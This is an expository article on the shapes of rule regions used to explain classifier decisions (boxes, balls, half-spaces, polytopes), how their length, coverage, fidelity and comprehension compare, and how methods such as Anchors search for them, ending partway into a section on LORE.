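# Boxes, balls and other shapes for rule-based explanations: effects on length, fidelity and comprehension

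## What a rule region is and how it is measured

A classifier is a model that assigns each input one of a fixed set of labels. Banks use classifiers to sort loan applications and hospitals use them to sort scans, but many of these models are too large for anyone to trace from input to label. A rule-based explanation covers one decision at a time. It consists of a set of possible inputs that includes the case at hand, called the rule region, and the claim that the classifier gives every input in that region the same label. For example, a refused applicant who earns under 50,000 and owes more than 25,000 might be told that the bank refuses everyone in that group.

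A classifier is a function f that maps each input in a feature space X to a label. X is the set of all possible inputs, and a feature is one measured property of an input, such as income. A rule region that explains the label of an input x is a set A that contains x and in which f(z) = f(x) for every input z. Methods that allow some error require this only for nearly every z in A.

*Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz, 2022) calls explanations of this kind "explicitly scoped rules". The region may have any shape, as long as it is easy to check whether a given input lies inside it. This condition excludes many explanations. Many popular ones fit a weighted sum of features to the model's behaviour near x, and Dasgupta and colleagues point out that they sometimes don't state how far "near" extends. A reader then can't tell whether the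 sum applies to the next case.

### Four shapes

Two features are enough to draw the shapes. In a square plot, the horizontal axis shows yearly income from 0 to 100,000, and the vertical axis shows outstanding debt from 0 to 50,000. If the classifier outputs "refuse" whenever debt exceeds half of income, the boundary is the diagonal from bottom left to top right, with the refusals above it. The applicant earns 40,000 and owes 30,000, a little above the diagonal.

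A **box** sets a range for one or more features. On the sheet, it is a rectangle with sides parallel to the sheet's edges, and it extends to the edge wherever the rule sets no limit. The sentence about earning under 50,000 and owing more than 25,000 describes a box.

A **ball** is the set of all inputs within a given distance, the radius, of a centre. On the sheet it is a disc, and in everyday words the rule is "The bank refuses everyone whose income and debt are close to yours." *Identifying the Most Explainable Classifier* (Mullins, 2019) uses balls as rule regions and allows the centre to be anywhere, as long as the ball contains the case to be explained. "Close" depends on the scale of the axes. A disc whose radius is a tenth of the sheet's width allows income to differ by up to 10,000 but debt by only 5,000, so it becomes an ellipse if both axes are redrawn to the same monetary scale.

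A **half-space** is the set of inputs for which a weighted sum of features stays on one side of a limit. On the sheet, it is everything on one side of a straight line. For example, the rule "The bank refuses everyone who owes more than half a year's income" describes a half-space where the weighted sum is debt minus half of yearly income and the limit is zero.

A **polytope** is the region where several half-spaces overlap. The rule "The bank refuses everyone who owes more than half a year's income and whose income and debt add up to less than 80,000" describes one. For this classifier, the second limit is unnecessary because the first already guarantees refusal. Polytopes become useful when the classifier's boundary has corners. A box is a polytope in which each limit concerns one feature.

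### Length, coverage and fidelity

The length of a rule is the number of conditions in it. Each limit counts as one condition here, so a range with a lower and an upper limit counts as two. Length works quite well for comparing boxes with each other but badly for comparing different shapes. A ball has a single condition, on distance from its centre, but a reader needs the centre's value for every feature to apply it. A half-space also has a single condition, which can include a weight for every feature.

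Coverage is the share of all inputs, weighted by a stated distribution, that fall in the region. Fidelity is the share of inputs in the region, weighted the same way, to which the classifier gives the rule's label. Both definitions come from work on box-shaped rules in *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018), which calls fidelity "precision". *Anchors* sets a minimum fidelity, 0.95 in its examples, and prefers the rule with the largest coverage among those that reach it. Dasgupta and colleagues observe that the same measure works for a region of any shape, including a ball around an example.

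Suppose now that incomes and debts spread evenly and independently over the sheet. Four rules for the same applicant come out as follows.

| Rule for "refuse" | Length | Coverage | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt above 10,000 | 1 | 80% | 60% |
| Income between 39,000 and 41,000, debt between 29,000 and 31,000 | 4 | 0.08% | 100% |
| Income below 50,000, debt above 25,000 | 2 | 25% | 100% |
| Debt above half of income | 1 | 50% | 100% |

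Neither a rule's fidelity nor its length means much alone, because one can make a rule perfectly faithful by shrinking its region far enough, or short by ignoring its errors. The rule at the top is as short as a rule can be, but it is wrong about two applicants in five. The tiny box below it is never wrong, but it describes only eight applicants in ten thousand, so it does little more than restate the case.

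Adding a condition to a rule can only shrink its region, so *Nothing Else Matters* (2016), an early account of such rules, predicts that longer rules will cover less. It also treats length as a stand-in for the reader's effort. An added condition can raise or lower fidelity, and it can lower it if it cuts away the correct part of the region.

Fidelity depends on the distribution of inputs as well as on the region. At a branch where nobody earns less than 30,000 and incomes are spread evenly above that, the rule "debt above 10,000" still covers 80% of applicants. Its fidelity drops from 60% to about 44%, even though the classifier and the rule haven't changed. Dasgupta and colleagues conclude that fidelity has to be measured again in each new setting. Their example is an animal recogniser, whose explanations can safely ignore marsupials in North America but not in Australia.

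### Comprehension

Unlike the three measures so far, comprehension requires a reader. It is what a reader can correctly do with an explanation, and researchers measure it with tasks. Two standard tasks come from *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017). In a simulation task, the reader gets an explanation and an input and predicts the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. In a counterfactual task, the reader also gets the output and states what would have to change for the model to give a different one. *Rules or Weights?* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) makes the counterfactual task exact by having the reader change one feature of x to produce a new input x′. The reader succeeds if f(x′) differs from f(x).

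A rule region does not suit these two tasks equally well. In a simulation task, the reader can predict the output immediately for an input inside the region. Outside it, the rule gives no information, so the correct answer is that one cannot tell. Counterfactual tasks are awkward for the same reason. Suppose the applicant reads the two-condition box as a necessary condition for refusal, when it is only a sufficient one, and raises income to 52,000 while still owing 30,000. The new application lies outside the box, but the bank still refuses it because 30,000 is more than half of 52,000.

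Some evidence suggests that people make this sort of mistake without noticing. Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, interviewed nine people about explanations of a credit model. When a question went beyond what an explanation contained, participants often invented a plausible assumption and answered from that. The explanations were feature-importance charts, counterfactuals and curves of the model's output, so the result applies to rules only by analogy, but it seems close to how people might reason about "everyone outside the box".

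Comprehension is also separate from how much a reader likes an explanation or claims to understand it. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, showed 200 people highlighted curves and asked them to predict a simulated AI's labels. Mean accuracy was 69% when the highlighting was fully correct and 52.5% when it overlapped the relevant stretch by only 55%, compared with 50% for guessing. Participants' own ratings tracked their accuracy only in the group that saw fully correct explanations. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from a study of non-experts and advises against relying on subjective ratings without an accompanying objective measure.

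### Which classifiers have rule regions at all

Methods such as Anchors and LORE search for rules that cover box-shaped regions, and are meant to work on any classifier. *The Shape of Explanations* (Mullins, 2023) uses topology to work out what a classifier must be like for such regions to exist. Topology is the branch of mathematics that studies which sets one can build from simple neighbourhoods.

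The construction begins with a family of candidate regions, for instance all boxes or all balls, without their boundaries. Mullins calls the property that defines the family a scalable rule if it meets two conditions:

1. Every point of the feature space lies in at least one region of the family.
2. Whenever two regions share a point, some region of the family contains that point and fits inside both.

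The second condition means that regions can be as small as necessary. Boxes and polytopes meet it because the overlap of two boxes is a box and the overlap of two polytopes is a polytope. Discs also meet it. The overlap of two discs is a lens, which is not a disc, but a small disc fits around any point of the lens. Half-spaces on their own do not meet it, because two of them can overlap in a wedge, and no half-space fits inside a wedge. A half-space can still explain a particular decision very well, as in the table, but the family of half-spaces is too coarse for the theory.

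A set is "open" if it is a union of regions from the family, and the open sets together form the explanation topology. An explanation scheme consists of the feature space X, the scalable rule φ, and a measure μ of coverage. If the probability distribution of inputs is known, μ is that distribution. Otherwise, Mullins suggests counting for discrete features and length, area or volume (Lebesgue measure) for continuous ones.

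A classifier is explainable under a scheme if every input, apart from a negligible set of edge cases, lies in a region of the chosen shape that carries a single label. The typical edge case is a point exactly on the boundary between two labels. The set of edge cases must have zero coverage and must also be "meagre", which roughly means that it consists of a countable number of pieces, each too thin to fill out any region. Mullins requires both because the number line can be split into two parts, one meagre and the other of zero length, so either condition alone would allow a very large set of edge cases.

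The theorem is that a classifier is explainable under a scheme if and only if, for each label, the set of inputs with that label is an open set plus some edge cases. If the classifier is explainable, every input with label y that has an explanation lies in a region where all points have label y. The union of these regions is an open set, and the remaining inputs with label y are edge cases. Conversely, an open set is a union of regions of the chosen shape, so any point in it lies in one of those regions, and that region is its explanation.

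The loan classifier refuses the points above the diagonal, which form an open set, and approves those on or below it. Any box around a point on the diagonal contains both labels, so the points on the diagonal have no explanation. The classifier still passes the test because the diagonal is a line, which has no area and is meagre.

Nearly all classifiers are explainable by this definition. Mullins also proves that if several classifiers are explainable under a scheme, so is the model that takes their majority vote, which covers random forests (large collections of decision trees that vote). One classifier that fails has a single continuous feature and gives label 1 to every rational number and label 0 to every irrational number. Every interval contains numbers of both kinds, so no number has an explanation. The rationals could still be excused as edge cases because there are only countably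 many of them, but the irrationals make up almost the whole line. Nobody deploys such a classifier, and Mullins conjectures, in admittedly imprecise terms, that all classifiers in actual use are explainable under typical schemes.

### Why balls and boxes explain the same classifiers

Two families of regions generate the same topology if, around any point in a region from either family, a region from the other fits inside that region. Balls and boxes meet this condition. For any point in a box, a ball centred on the point with radius equal to the distance to the nearest side stays within the box. For any point in a ball, at distance g from the surface, a cube centred on the point and extending g/√n in both directions along each axis stays within the ball, where n is the number of features.

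So wherever a box explanation exists, a ball explanation does too, and vice versa. If coverage is measured the same way, boxes and balls can explain exactly the same classifiers. The argument extends to polytopes and any other family of shapes that generates the usual topology. Mullins derives from it a first principle that explanations can take nearly any desired shape when the features are continuous.

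Exchanging the ball for a cube preserves the existence of a region but may lose most of its size, because the cube inside the ball reaches only g/√n, which is a tenth of the gap when there are 100 features. The theorem also doesn't address how long a rule is or whether anyone can read it. Mullins mentions that users may prefer shorter rules or particular features but doesn't take this further. In the 2019 paper, Mullins draws a badly overfitted decision tree, one that has learned accidents of its training data, with a small stray pocket of one label. A point in that pocket still has an explanation, but it covers only a tiny region.

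Region size distinguishes some classifiers that the existence theorem treats alike. The same earlier paper measures coverage at a point by the radius of the largest ball that contains the point and stays within its label. If the classifier has a flat boundary, there is no largest ball, because a ball can keep growing without losing the point or crossing the boundary if its centre moves directly away from the boundary as its radius increases. Mullins proves that, ignoring points on the boundary, this holds at every point only for classifiers with two labels and one flat boundary.

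Admitting only regions that cover at least some minimum share of applicants, say 10%, would fix this but break condition 2. Two boxes that each cover exactly 10% may overlap in a region covering only 1%, and no region covering 10% fits inside that overlap. The family then no longer generates a topology in the required way, so the proof no longer holds. Mullins lists a coverage guarantee as an open problem.

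If a rule needs only 95% fidelity, more regions qualify, but they may cross the boundary between labels, and the description of explainable classifiers in terms of open sets no longer applies. Anchors tolerates such errors, so the theorem describes an idealised version of Anchors. A region may also reveal little about the model. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) calls an explanation informative if it narrows down how the model could behave, given the models one considers plausible. It concludes that anchors are uninformative when the plausible models are decision trees.

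### Bounded rules and their minimum length

Mullins's second principle is to use only bounded rules when some features lack a natural maximum or minimum and the distribution of inputs is unknown. A bounded rule sets a maximum or minimum wherever a feature lacks a natural one.

This is because coverage without a distribution is measured by area. If income on the loan sheet had no upper limit and debt were still capped at 50,000, the rules "debt above 10,000" and "debt above 40,000" would both describe strips of infinite area. The first strip contains the second and is four times as tall, but their coverage would be the same, so it couldn't be used to rank them. An upper limit on income makes both areas finite, so they can be compared.

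Balls always satisfy the principle. Half-spaces violate it whenever they extend without end along an unbounded feature. A box satisfies it only if the rule sets an upper limit on each feature without a maximum and a lower limit on each feature without a minimum. The box therefore needs at least one condition for each unbounded feature, and two if the feature is unbounded in both directions. With 30 features like income, which start at zero and have no maximum, the shortest permissible box has 30 conditions, even if the classifier's labels depend on debt alone. A bank with good records of past applicants can avoid this requirement by using them to estimate the distribution and measuring a region by the share of applicants it covers, which is finite however far the region extends.

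## Length and coverage of boxes, balls and polytopes, calculated

Counting only conditions makes balls and half-spaces look simpler than they are, because one condition can use every feature. A fair comparison of shapes therefore also requires counting the numbers in the rule and the arithmetic steps a reader must do to test a new case.

### Three ways to count length

Each limit in a box adds one number and one comparison, but no arithmetic. Papers differ in how they count these limits. *Scientific Theory of a Black-Box* (2026) measures a rule's length by the number of features it limits, so "income between 39,000 and 41,000" has length one. *Computing Rule-Based Explanations by Leveraging Counterfactuals* (2022) counts every limit, so the same range has length two. Its longest box, the "trivial rule", has 2n limits for n features and fixes each feature at its value in the case being explained,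 so it covers only inputs identical to that case. The paper rejects this rule as too long to be interpretable.

To test a case against a ball, a reader subtracts the centre's value from each feature, squares the differences, adds them up and compares the total with the squared radius. To test it against a half-space, the reader multiplies each feature by its weight, adds up the products and compares the total with a threshold. The operation counts for ten features are as follows.

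| Rule | Conditions | Numbers stated | Additions, subtractions and multiplications | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box with one limit on each of two features | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Box with two limits on every feature | 20 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Ball | 1 | 11 | 29 | 1 |
| Half-space with a weight for every feature | 1 | 11 | 19 | 1 |
| Polytope of five such half-spaces | 5 | 55 | 95 | 5 |

These are upper bounds. A reader can stop checking a box at the first limit the case doesn't meet. Simple weights also shorten a half-space: "debt above half of income" needs only one number, as does "the ten features add up to at most 1". If the ball is centred on the applicant's own case, the applicant already knows ten of the eleven numbers, all except the radius.

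The ball's row assumes that all features share a scale. If they don't, the rule must also state how to weigh a year of age against a thousand of income, for example, and this can require up to ten more numbers. The distance includes every feature, even those the classifier ignores, so a new applicant can match the centre on everything relevant and still fall outside. Giving a feature zero weight removes it from the distance, but the region is then a cylinder, not a ball.

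### Three classifiers on the unit cube

How much each shape covers depends on the classifier. Suppose that each of n features runs from 0 to 1 and that inputs spread evenly over the resulting cube, so that coverage equals volume. Three classifiers show how far the shapes can differ:

- The **sum classifier** gives label 1 when the features add up to at most 1. With two features, this class is a triangle.
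- The **single-feature classifier** gives label 1 when the first feature is at most 0.5.
- The **ball classifier** gives label 1 within a distance of 0.5 from the centre of the cube.

The table shows how much of the label-1 class the largest box, ball and half-space each cover. Boxes and balls must lie entirely inside both the class and the cube, and only the part of the half-space inside the cube counts. Every rule therefore has 100% fidelity.

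| Classifier | Features | Largest box | Largest ball | Largest half-space |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 2 | 50% | 54% | 100% |
| Sum | 3 | 22% | 24% | 100% |
| Sum | 10 | 0.036% | 0.006% | 100% |
| Single-feature | 2 | 100% | 39% | 100% |
| Single-feature | 3 | 100% | 13% | 100% |
| Single-feature | 10 | 100% | 0.0005% | 100% |
| Ball | 2 | 64% | 100% | 0% |
| Ball | 3 | 37% | 100% | 0% |
| Ball | 10 | 0.4% | 100% | 0% |

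For the sum classifier, a box that starts at zero on every feature lies inside the class exactly when its top corner does, because that corner has the largest sum. Its sides can therefore add up to at most 1. For a fixed total, the product of the sides is largest when they are all equal, so the largest such box limits each of the n features to at most 1/n and has volume 1/nⁿ. The class has volume 1/n!, so the box covers n!/nⁿ of it. Each extra feature divides that share by a number between 2 and 2.72.

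This box needs all n conditions. If it left one feature free, that feature could reach 1, and the rule would be right only where all the others are zero. Tilting the box doesn't increase its coverage, since *Parallelotopes of maximum volume in a simplex* (1999) proves that no box covers more than n!/nⁿ of such a class, even if its sides slant.

The largest ball touches every face of the class. If its radius is r, its centre has the value r on every feature, and its distance from the sloping face, (1 − nr)/√n, must also equal r, so r = 1/(n + √n). With two or three features, the ball covers slightly more than the box. With four or more, the box covers more, and with ten it covers six times as much. Rescaling the features can't improve the ball's coverage here, because the best scales are equal.

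The largest region doesn't contain every case. For example, the input (0.9, 0.05) belongs to the class but lies outside the largest box. The largest box that does contain it limits the first feature to 0.9 and the second to 0.1, and covers 18% of the class. If every case in the triangle gets the largest box that contains it, the boxes cover 46% of the class on average, close to the maximum of 50%.

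Requiring perfect fidelity reduces coverage much more. With two features, a box with 95% fidelity, the minimum in the examples in *Anchors*, can limit both features to 0.594 and contain 67% of the class. With ten features, the limit on each can rise from 0.1 to about 0.154, which raises the share of the class covered from 0.036% to about 2.5%. Allowing one error in twenty therefore increases coverage about seventyfold, although the rule still has ten conditions and misses nearly all of the class.

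**The single-feature classifier.** The box needs one condition, "first feature at most 0.5", which also defines a half-space. A ball must fit between 0 and 0.5 on the first feature, so its radius can't exceed 0.25. This also limits its width to 0.5 on each of the other features, even though the classifier doesn't use them.

The ball's coverage depends heavily on the requirement that it stay inside the cube. Without that requirement, the ball could keep growing away from the flat boundary, and with ten features it would cover over 99% of the class at a radius of 1,000. But the rule would then be a half-space written in a less readable form. It would no longer mean "close to this example", because the ball's centre would be an impossible input, such as an applicant with an income far below zero.

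When a classifier's class is a ball of radius r in n dimensions, the largest box inside it is a cube with sides 2r/√n. No half-space fits inside the class, because any half-space that overlaps the unit cube includes at least one of the cube's corners, and the ball doesn't reach them.

Several half-spaces together do better, though matching a ball exactly takes infinitely many. With two features, a regular octagon covers 90% of the disc with eight conditions. *Gaussian Approximation of Convex Sets by Intersections of Halfspaces* (De, Nadimpalli and Servedio, 2023) cites an earlier proof that approximating a ball to a fixed accuracy by volume takes a number of half-spaces that is exponential in the number of features.

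### Slant and width

Some of these losses arise because the box has too few sides, and others because its sides must follow the axes. *Finding all Maximal Area Parallelograms in a Convex Polygon* (Jin, 2017) reports older theorems that help to separate the two. A class is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. With two features, every convex class contains a parallelogram that covers at least half of it, or at least 2/π (64%) if the class is also symmetric about a centre. With three features, the guaranteed share for convex classes is 3!/3³, or 22%. So if the box may be any parallelogram, no convex class with two features has to lose more than the triangle does, and no symmetric one has to lose more than the disc.

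Axis-aligned boxes have no such minimum. If a classifier gives label 1 when two features differ by at most 0.1, the class is a diagonal strip with an area of 0.19. The width and height of any box inside the strip add up to at most 0.2, so the largest box is a square of area 0.01, about 5% of the class. If the permitted difference shrinks to 0.01, the share drops to 0.5%, while a polytope with two conditions still covers the whole class. *Largest Inscribed Rectangles in Geometric Convex Sets* (Behroozi, 2019) gives an optimisation method for finding the largest axis-aligned box in less regular convex classes.

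The difference between a box and a ball also depends on how distance is measured. If the distance between two inputs is the largest difference on any single feature, the points within a radius r of a centre form a cube with sides 2r, which is both a box and a ball. De and colleagues note that this cube takes 2n limits for n features. It can still be described briefly, for example as "every feature within 0.05 of yours". The number of widths that may vary therefore matters more than whether the shape is called a box or a ball. A ball has one width for all features, while a box has a separate width for each. When a width reaches a feature's full range, the condition on that feature disappears and the rule becomes shorter.

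Roundness also has a cost of its own. For the single-feature classifier with ten features, the shares come out as follows.

| | Round | Square |
|---|---|---|
| One width for all features | 0.0005% | 0.2% |
| A separate width for each feature | 0.25% | 100% |

The bottom left entry is a ball after the best possible rescaling, which gives the nine irrelevant features half the weight of the relevant one. Separate widths multiply the share by about 500, and square sides by about 400. For the sum and ball classifiers, separate widths don't increase the share, because the best box is a cube.

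### Repairing a poor fit with more boxes

If one box covers too little of a class, several can cover more. For the sum classifier with two features, m boxes that share a corner at the origin and have their opposite corners on the diagonal boundary form a staircase. It leaves m + 1 triangles uncovered under the diagonal, and their bases add up to 1. Their total area is smallest when the triangles are equal, so the corners should be evenly spaced. The uncovered area is then 1/(2(m + 1)), and the staircase covers m/(m + 1) of the class.

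One box covers 50%, three cover 75% and nine cover 90%. Covering 99% takes 99 boxes, or 198 conditions, although a half-space describes the same class with one condition. The same problem occurs in optimisation with several competing goals, where analysts measure a set of solutions by the area under such a staircase. *Hypervolume-Optimal $\mu$-Distributions on Line/Plane-based Pareto Fronts in Three Dimensions* (2021) credits two groups with proving that even spacing is optimal on a straight boundary.

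With three features, the boundary is a triangle, and the corners need to fill it in two directions. If they form a regular triangular grid, covering 90% takes 406 boxes. A different arrangement may need somewhat fewer. In numerical experiments with three dimensions, *The Magnitude of Dominated Sets* (Emmerich, 2026) found that corners that fill the interior of such a boundary give more volume than complete regular grids.

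Whether this matters depends on who reads the rule. An applicant needs only one of the nine boxes, which has two conditions and covers between 18% and 50% of the class. An auditor who wants to know the whole class needs all nine boxes or the half-space.

Exact results also exist for yes/no features, where a box fixes the answers to some questions and leaves the others free. A classifier that gives label 1 when at least half of n answers are "yes" is a half-space with equal weights. Blais and Tan (2013), in *Approximating Boolean functions with depth-2 circuits*, cite a theorem by Quine that describing this classifier exactly takes at least as many boxes as there are ways to choose n/2 answers from n, and that some box needs at least n/2 conditions. Ten questions therefore need at least 252 boxes, and twenty need at least 184,756.

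An example with ten questions shows why. An input with exactly five "yes" answers has just enough for label 1. Its box must fix all five, because changing any of them to "no" would change the label. The box then contains no other input with exactly five "yes" answers, so each of the 252 such inputs needs its own box.

Allowing errors greatly reduces this number of boxes. O'Donnell and Wimmer (2007), in *Approximation by DNF*, prove that for any fixed error rate, the number needed is at most 2 raised to a multiple of √n. This bound is the best possible apart from the constant in the exponent. Without errors, the exponent grows almost in proportion to n.

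For some classifiers, neither boxes nor polytopes give a short description. One example is the classifier that assigns label 1 when the number of "yes" answers to n questions is odd. An exact box has to fix every answer, since changing any one reverses the label. Blais and Tan prove that tolerating an error rate ε reduces the necessary length only to (1 − 2ε)n. With twenty questions and 5% errors, the rule still needs 18 conditions. At error rates below 1/16, a single polytope needs a number of half-spaces exponential in n.

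### What axis-aligned cuts cost in clustering

Clustering offers another way to measure what is lost by using boxes. A clustering algorithm divides data into k groups by assigning each point to the nearest of k centres. The resulting regions are polytopes. Gupta, Pittu and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Price of Explainability for Clustering* that each polytope may have up to k − 1 limits, and that each limit may involve every feature. A threshold tree replaces the polytopes with k boxes, one for each group, by comparing one feature with a limit at each step. The tree uses at most k − 1 features, however many the data have.

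The cost of a clustering is the total distance from the points to their centres. The "price of explainability" is the worst-case ratio of the best tree's cost to the cost of the best unrestricted clustering. This ratio differs from fidelity, which counts a point as an error if it moves to another centre, even when that centre is almost as close and the cost hardly changes.

In the k-medians version, distance is the sum of the differences on each feature. Gupta and colleagues prove that the price of explainability for k groups is at most 1 + H, where H = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(k − 1). This bound is 2 for two groups, 3.8 for ten and 6.2 for a hundred. They derive it by analysing a simple algorithm that repeatedly picks a cut at random from those that separate at least two remaining centres.

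The sum comes from the algorithm's worst case, in which a data point has one centre at distance 1 and k − 1 others at a huge distance D, each along a different axis. The probability that a random cut separates the point from a centre is proportional to the distance between them. While j distant centres remain, the cut removes the near centre with a probability of about 1/(jD). If that happens, the point ends up with a centre at distance D, so this stage adds about 1/j to its expected distance. The stages together add H to the original distance of 1.

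No other algorithm can do much better in general. Gupta and colleagues construct data for which every tree has an objective value nearly ln k times the optimum when k is large. *Early Discoveries of Algorithmist I* (Kulkarni, 2026) reports an AI research agent's proof that the 1 + H bound is achievable without random choices if either the number of groups or the number of features is fixed.

The loss is greater for k-means, which squares distances and so penalises distant assignments more. It grows at least in proportion to k and at most in proportion to k ln ln k. *Explainable $k$-Means and $k$-Medians Clustering* (2020), the first paper on the subject, gave an upper bound proportional to k².

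That paper also shows that a tree may need many features. Deng, Karthik C. S. and colleagues (2023) describe the example in *Impossibility of Depth Reduction in Explainable Clustering*. It has one group at the origin and one at distance 1 along each axis. A box that contains the origin but none of the other groups must limit every feature. A half-space separates the origin group with a single condition, "the features add up to less than 0.5", and so does a small ball.

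Deng and colleagues prove that long trees can be unavoidable even with two features. In their construction, each new group has points on both sides of the earlier groups, so any cut between the earlier groups would also split the new one. A correct tree has to remove the groups one at a time from the outside in, which takes k − 1 levels, and removing even one level can make the clustering error arbitrarily large. This length matters more to someone who follows the tree from the top than to someone who receives only the final box, because a box with two features never needs more than four limits, however many questions led to it.

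These theorems describe the worst possible data. *ExKMC* (2020) allows several boxes per group, as in the staircase, and tests this on eleven datasets. Trees with two to four times as many boxes as groups came within 1–2% of the k-means objective that standard k-means reached.

### When inputs do not spread evenly

Real data don't spread evenly over a cube, which changes the figures for the three classifiers. With ten features and evenly spread inputs, the sum classifier gives label 1 to only one input in 3.6 million. Much of the apparent failure of boxes and balls in high dimensions comes from measuring volume where there may be no data.

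Features often depend on one another, so the data vary in fewer ways than there are features. In *Which Spatial Partition Trees are Adaptive to Intrinsic Dimension?*, Verma, Kpotufe and Dasgupta (2012) give the example of 12 sensors on a robotic arm with only two joints. In another of their datasets, each image of a rotating teapot has 1,500 pixels, but the images differ only in the angle of rotation.

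Axis-aligned cuts exploit this structure less well than slanted ones. Verma and colleagues study trees that repeatedly divide data into smaller cells. A tree with axis-aligned cuts may need as many levels as there are features to halve the diameter of its cells. If the cuts run in random directions, the number of levels needed depends only on the number of independent ways the data vary.

The number of half-spaces a polytope needs to approximate a ball also depends on how the inputs are distributed. De and colleagues show that if each of n features independently follows a bell curve, approximating a ball that contains half of all inputs takes a number of half-spaces that grows exponentially in √n. If the approximation is measured by volume instead, the number grows exponentially in n.

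Dependence between features can lower or raise the coverage of boxes. Suppose that two features always add up to either 0.9 or 1.1, with half of the inputs spread evenly along each line. The sum classifier gives label 1 to the inputs on the lower line. Any box that avoids the upper line covers at most 22% of the lower one, compared with at most 50% of the class when inputs are spread evenly over the unit square. The half-space still covers the whole class.

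Suppose instead that ten features always have equal values, spread evenly between 0 and 1. The sum classifier gives label 1 when that common value is at most 0.1. The earlier best box, which limits every feature to 0.1, now covers the whole class instead of 0.036%, and the best ball covers 48% instead of 0.006%. Nine of the box's conditions are unnecessary, because "first feature at most 0.1" alone picks out the same inputs with perfect fidelity. But if the features became independent, each spread evenly between 0 and 1, the fidelity of this one-condition rule would fall to about two in a million.

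## Producing box-shaped rules

The best boxes for the sum, single-feature and ball classifiers came from formulas, because each class had a simple known shape. The classes of a trained model seldom have such simple shapes, so software has to search for a box. Anchors and LORE search by sending inputs to the model and recording its labels. Formal methods translate the model into equations or logic, which lets a solver prove that a box contains no errors.

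### Anchors

The Anchors method of Ribeiro and colleagues begins with an empty rule that covers every input. It then builds the rule up in a loop:

1. Form candidate rules by adding to the current rule one more condition that the case x meets.
2. Estimate each candidate's fidelity by drawing inputs that satisfy it and asking the model for their labels. For tabular data, the features in the rule stay fixed and the others take their values from rows of a real dataset.
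3. Stop if a candidate reaches the fidelity threshold with high confidence. Otherwise, keep the most faithful candidates and go back to step 1.

Step 2 takes most of the computing time, so Anchors doesn't sample all candidates equally. It keeps a confidence interval for each candidate's fidelity. In every round it samples from the candidate with the highest estimate and from whichever other candidate has the highest upper limit. It stops once the first candidate's lower limit is within a set tolerance of the second's upper limit. Ribeiro and colleagues use a tolerance of 0.1, so the chosen candidate may be up to ten percentage points less faithful than the best one.

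*Nothing Else Matters*, the 2016 forerunner of Anchors, looked for the shortest rule with high fidelity. A search that keeps only one rule at a time can't undo a bad early choice, so Anchors keeps ten and returns the valid rule with the largest coverage. It also drops any candidate that covers less than the best valid rule so far, because adding conditions can't increase the candidate's coverage. *A Sea of Words* (2022) reports that for text, the default code minimises length instead, because coverage can take a lot of computation.

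Before its search starts, Anchors divides each numeric feature into bins, usually with equal numbers of training cases in each. A condition on a numeric feature then requires its value to be in the same bin as x's value, so the sides of the box can lie only at the edges of bins.

Suppose Anchors divides income and debt on the loan sheet into four equal bins each. The applicant who earns 40,000 and owes 30,000 is in the second income bin and the third debt bin.

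| Rule for "refuse" | Coverage | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| No conditions | 100% | 50% |
| Income 25,000–50,000 | 25% | 62.5% |
| Debt 25,000–37,500 | 25% | 62.5% |
| Both | 6.25% | 100% |

The search ends at the last rule, which has four limits. The rule "income below 50,000, debt above 25,000" is just as faithful, has only two limits and covers four times as many applicants. The last rule has two extra limits only because the bins have edges there. A version of the search that could merge neighbouring bins would find the larger box. With ten bins per feature and no merging, the rule would cover only 1% of applicants.

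Coarse bins can also leave no valid rule. The bank refuses an applicant who earns 38,000 and owes 22,000. With four bins per feature, the smallest box around this applicant runs from 25,000 to 50,000 in income and from 12,500 to 25,000 in debt, and the diagonal boundary cuts it exactly in half. No other rule made from these bins has a fidelity above 62.5%, and merging bins would raise this maximum only to 92%. With ten bins, there is a box that contains only refusals.

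Alibi, a software library that implements the method of Ribeiro and colleagues, returns a rule even when none reaches the fidelity threshold. It picks the rule with the largest coverage among those that failed, so users need to check the fidelity reported with it. The Alan Turing Institute lists arbitrary thresholds among the drawbacks of binning. A reader who sees "income 25,000–50,000" may well assume that something changes at 25,000, but that limit comes from the spread of the data, not from the model.

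A higher fidelity threshold tends to make rules longer and narrower, and it requires more queries to the model. Keeping more candidates at each step slows the search but can find a rule with more coverage. A larger tolerance speeds up the search but accepts weaker conditions, so the rule may need more of them.

A long rule with tiny coverage usually means the case lies near the boundary between labels. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a man to whom a model gave only a 57% probability of earning over $50,000. The rule for him has conditions on nine of his twelve features. A reader can learn from it that the decision was close, but little else about the model.

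By contrast, if the model gives 96% of sampled inputs the same label, an empty rule, with no conditions, already passes a threshold of 95%. It is correct, but it doesn't distinguish this case from any other. Two rules with different labels can also apply to the same input, because each allows some errors. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest alerting the user when this happens and perhaps raising the threshold.

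Rules often have low coverage even when nothing has gone wrong. Across three datasets and three types of model, the average rule covered between 1.1% and 28.6% of test cases. The lowest figure came from a neural network that predicted whether released prisoners would be rearrested, and the highest from a logistic regression on loans. A well-chosen set of rules can cover far more cases than a single rule. For a boosted-tree model on the rearrest data, individual rules covered 4.8% of cases on average, but ten rules that the software picked for their joint coverage together covered about 50%.

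**Reusing earlier rules.** Later work has mostly tried to make Anchors faster or extend it to new kinds of data. *MAnchors* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2025) saves the half-finished rules from earlier explanations. When a similar case comes up, it replaces each condition with the closest match in the new case and continues the search from there. For the language model Llama 3 8B, judging the sentiment of film reviews, this cut the average time per explanation from 513 seconds to 59. For the other models tested, across three kinds of task, it was roughly twice as fast as Anchors.

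When the reused conditions don't suit the new case, the search has to add more to reach the threshold. With Llama, the average rule grew from 4.3 conditions to 5.4, and coverage fell from 10% to 9%. Requiring a closer match before reusing a rule reduces this loss but saves less time.

### LORE

LORE, introduced by Guidotti, Pedreschi and colleagues (2018) in *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems*, fits a small decision tree to the model's behaviour around x. The tree's splits set the limits, so LORE doesn't need bins.

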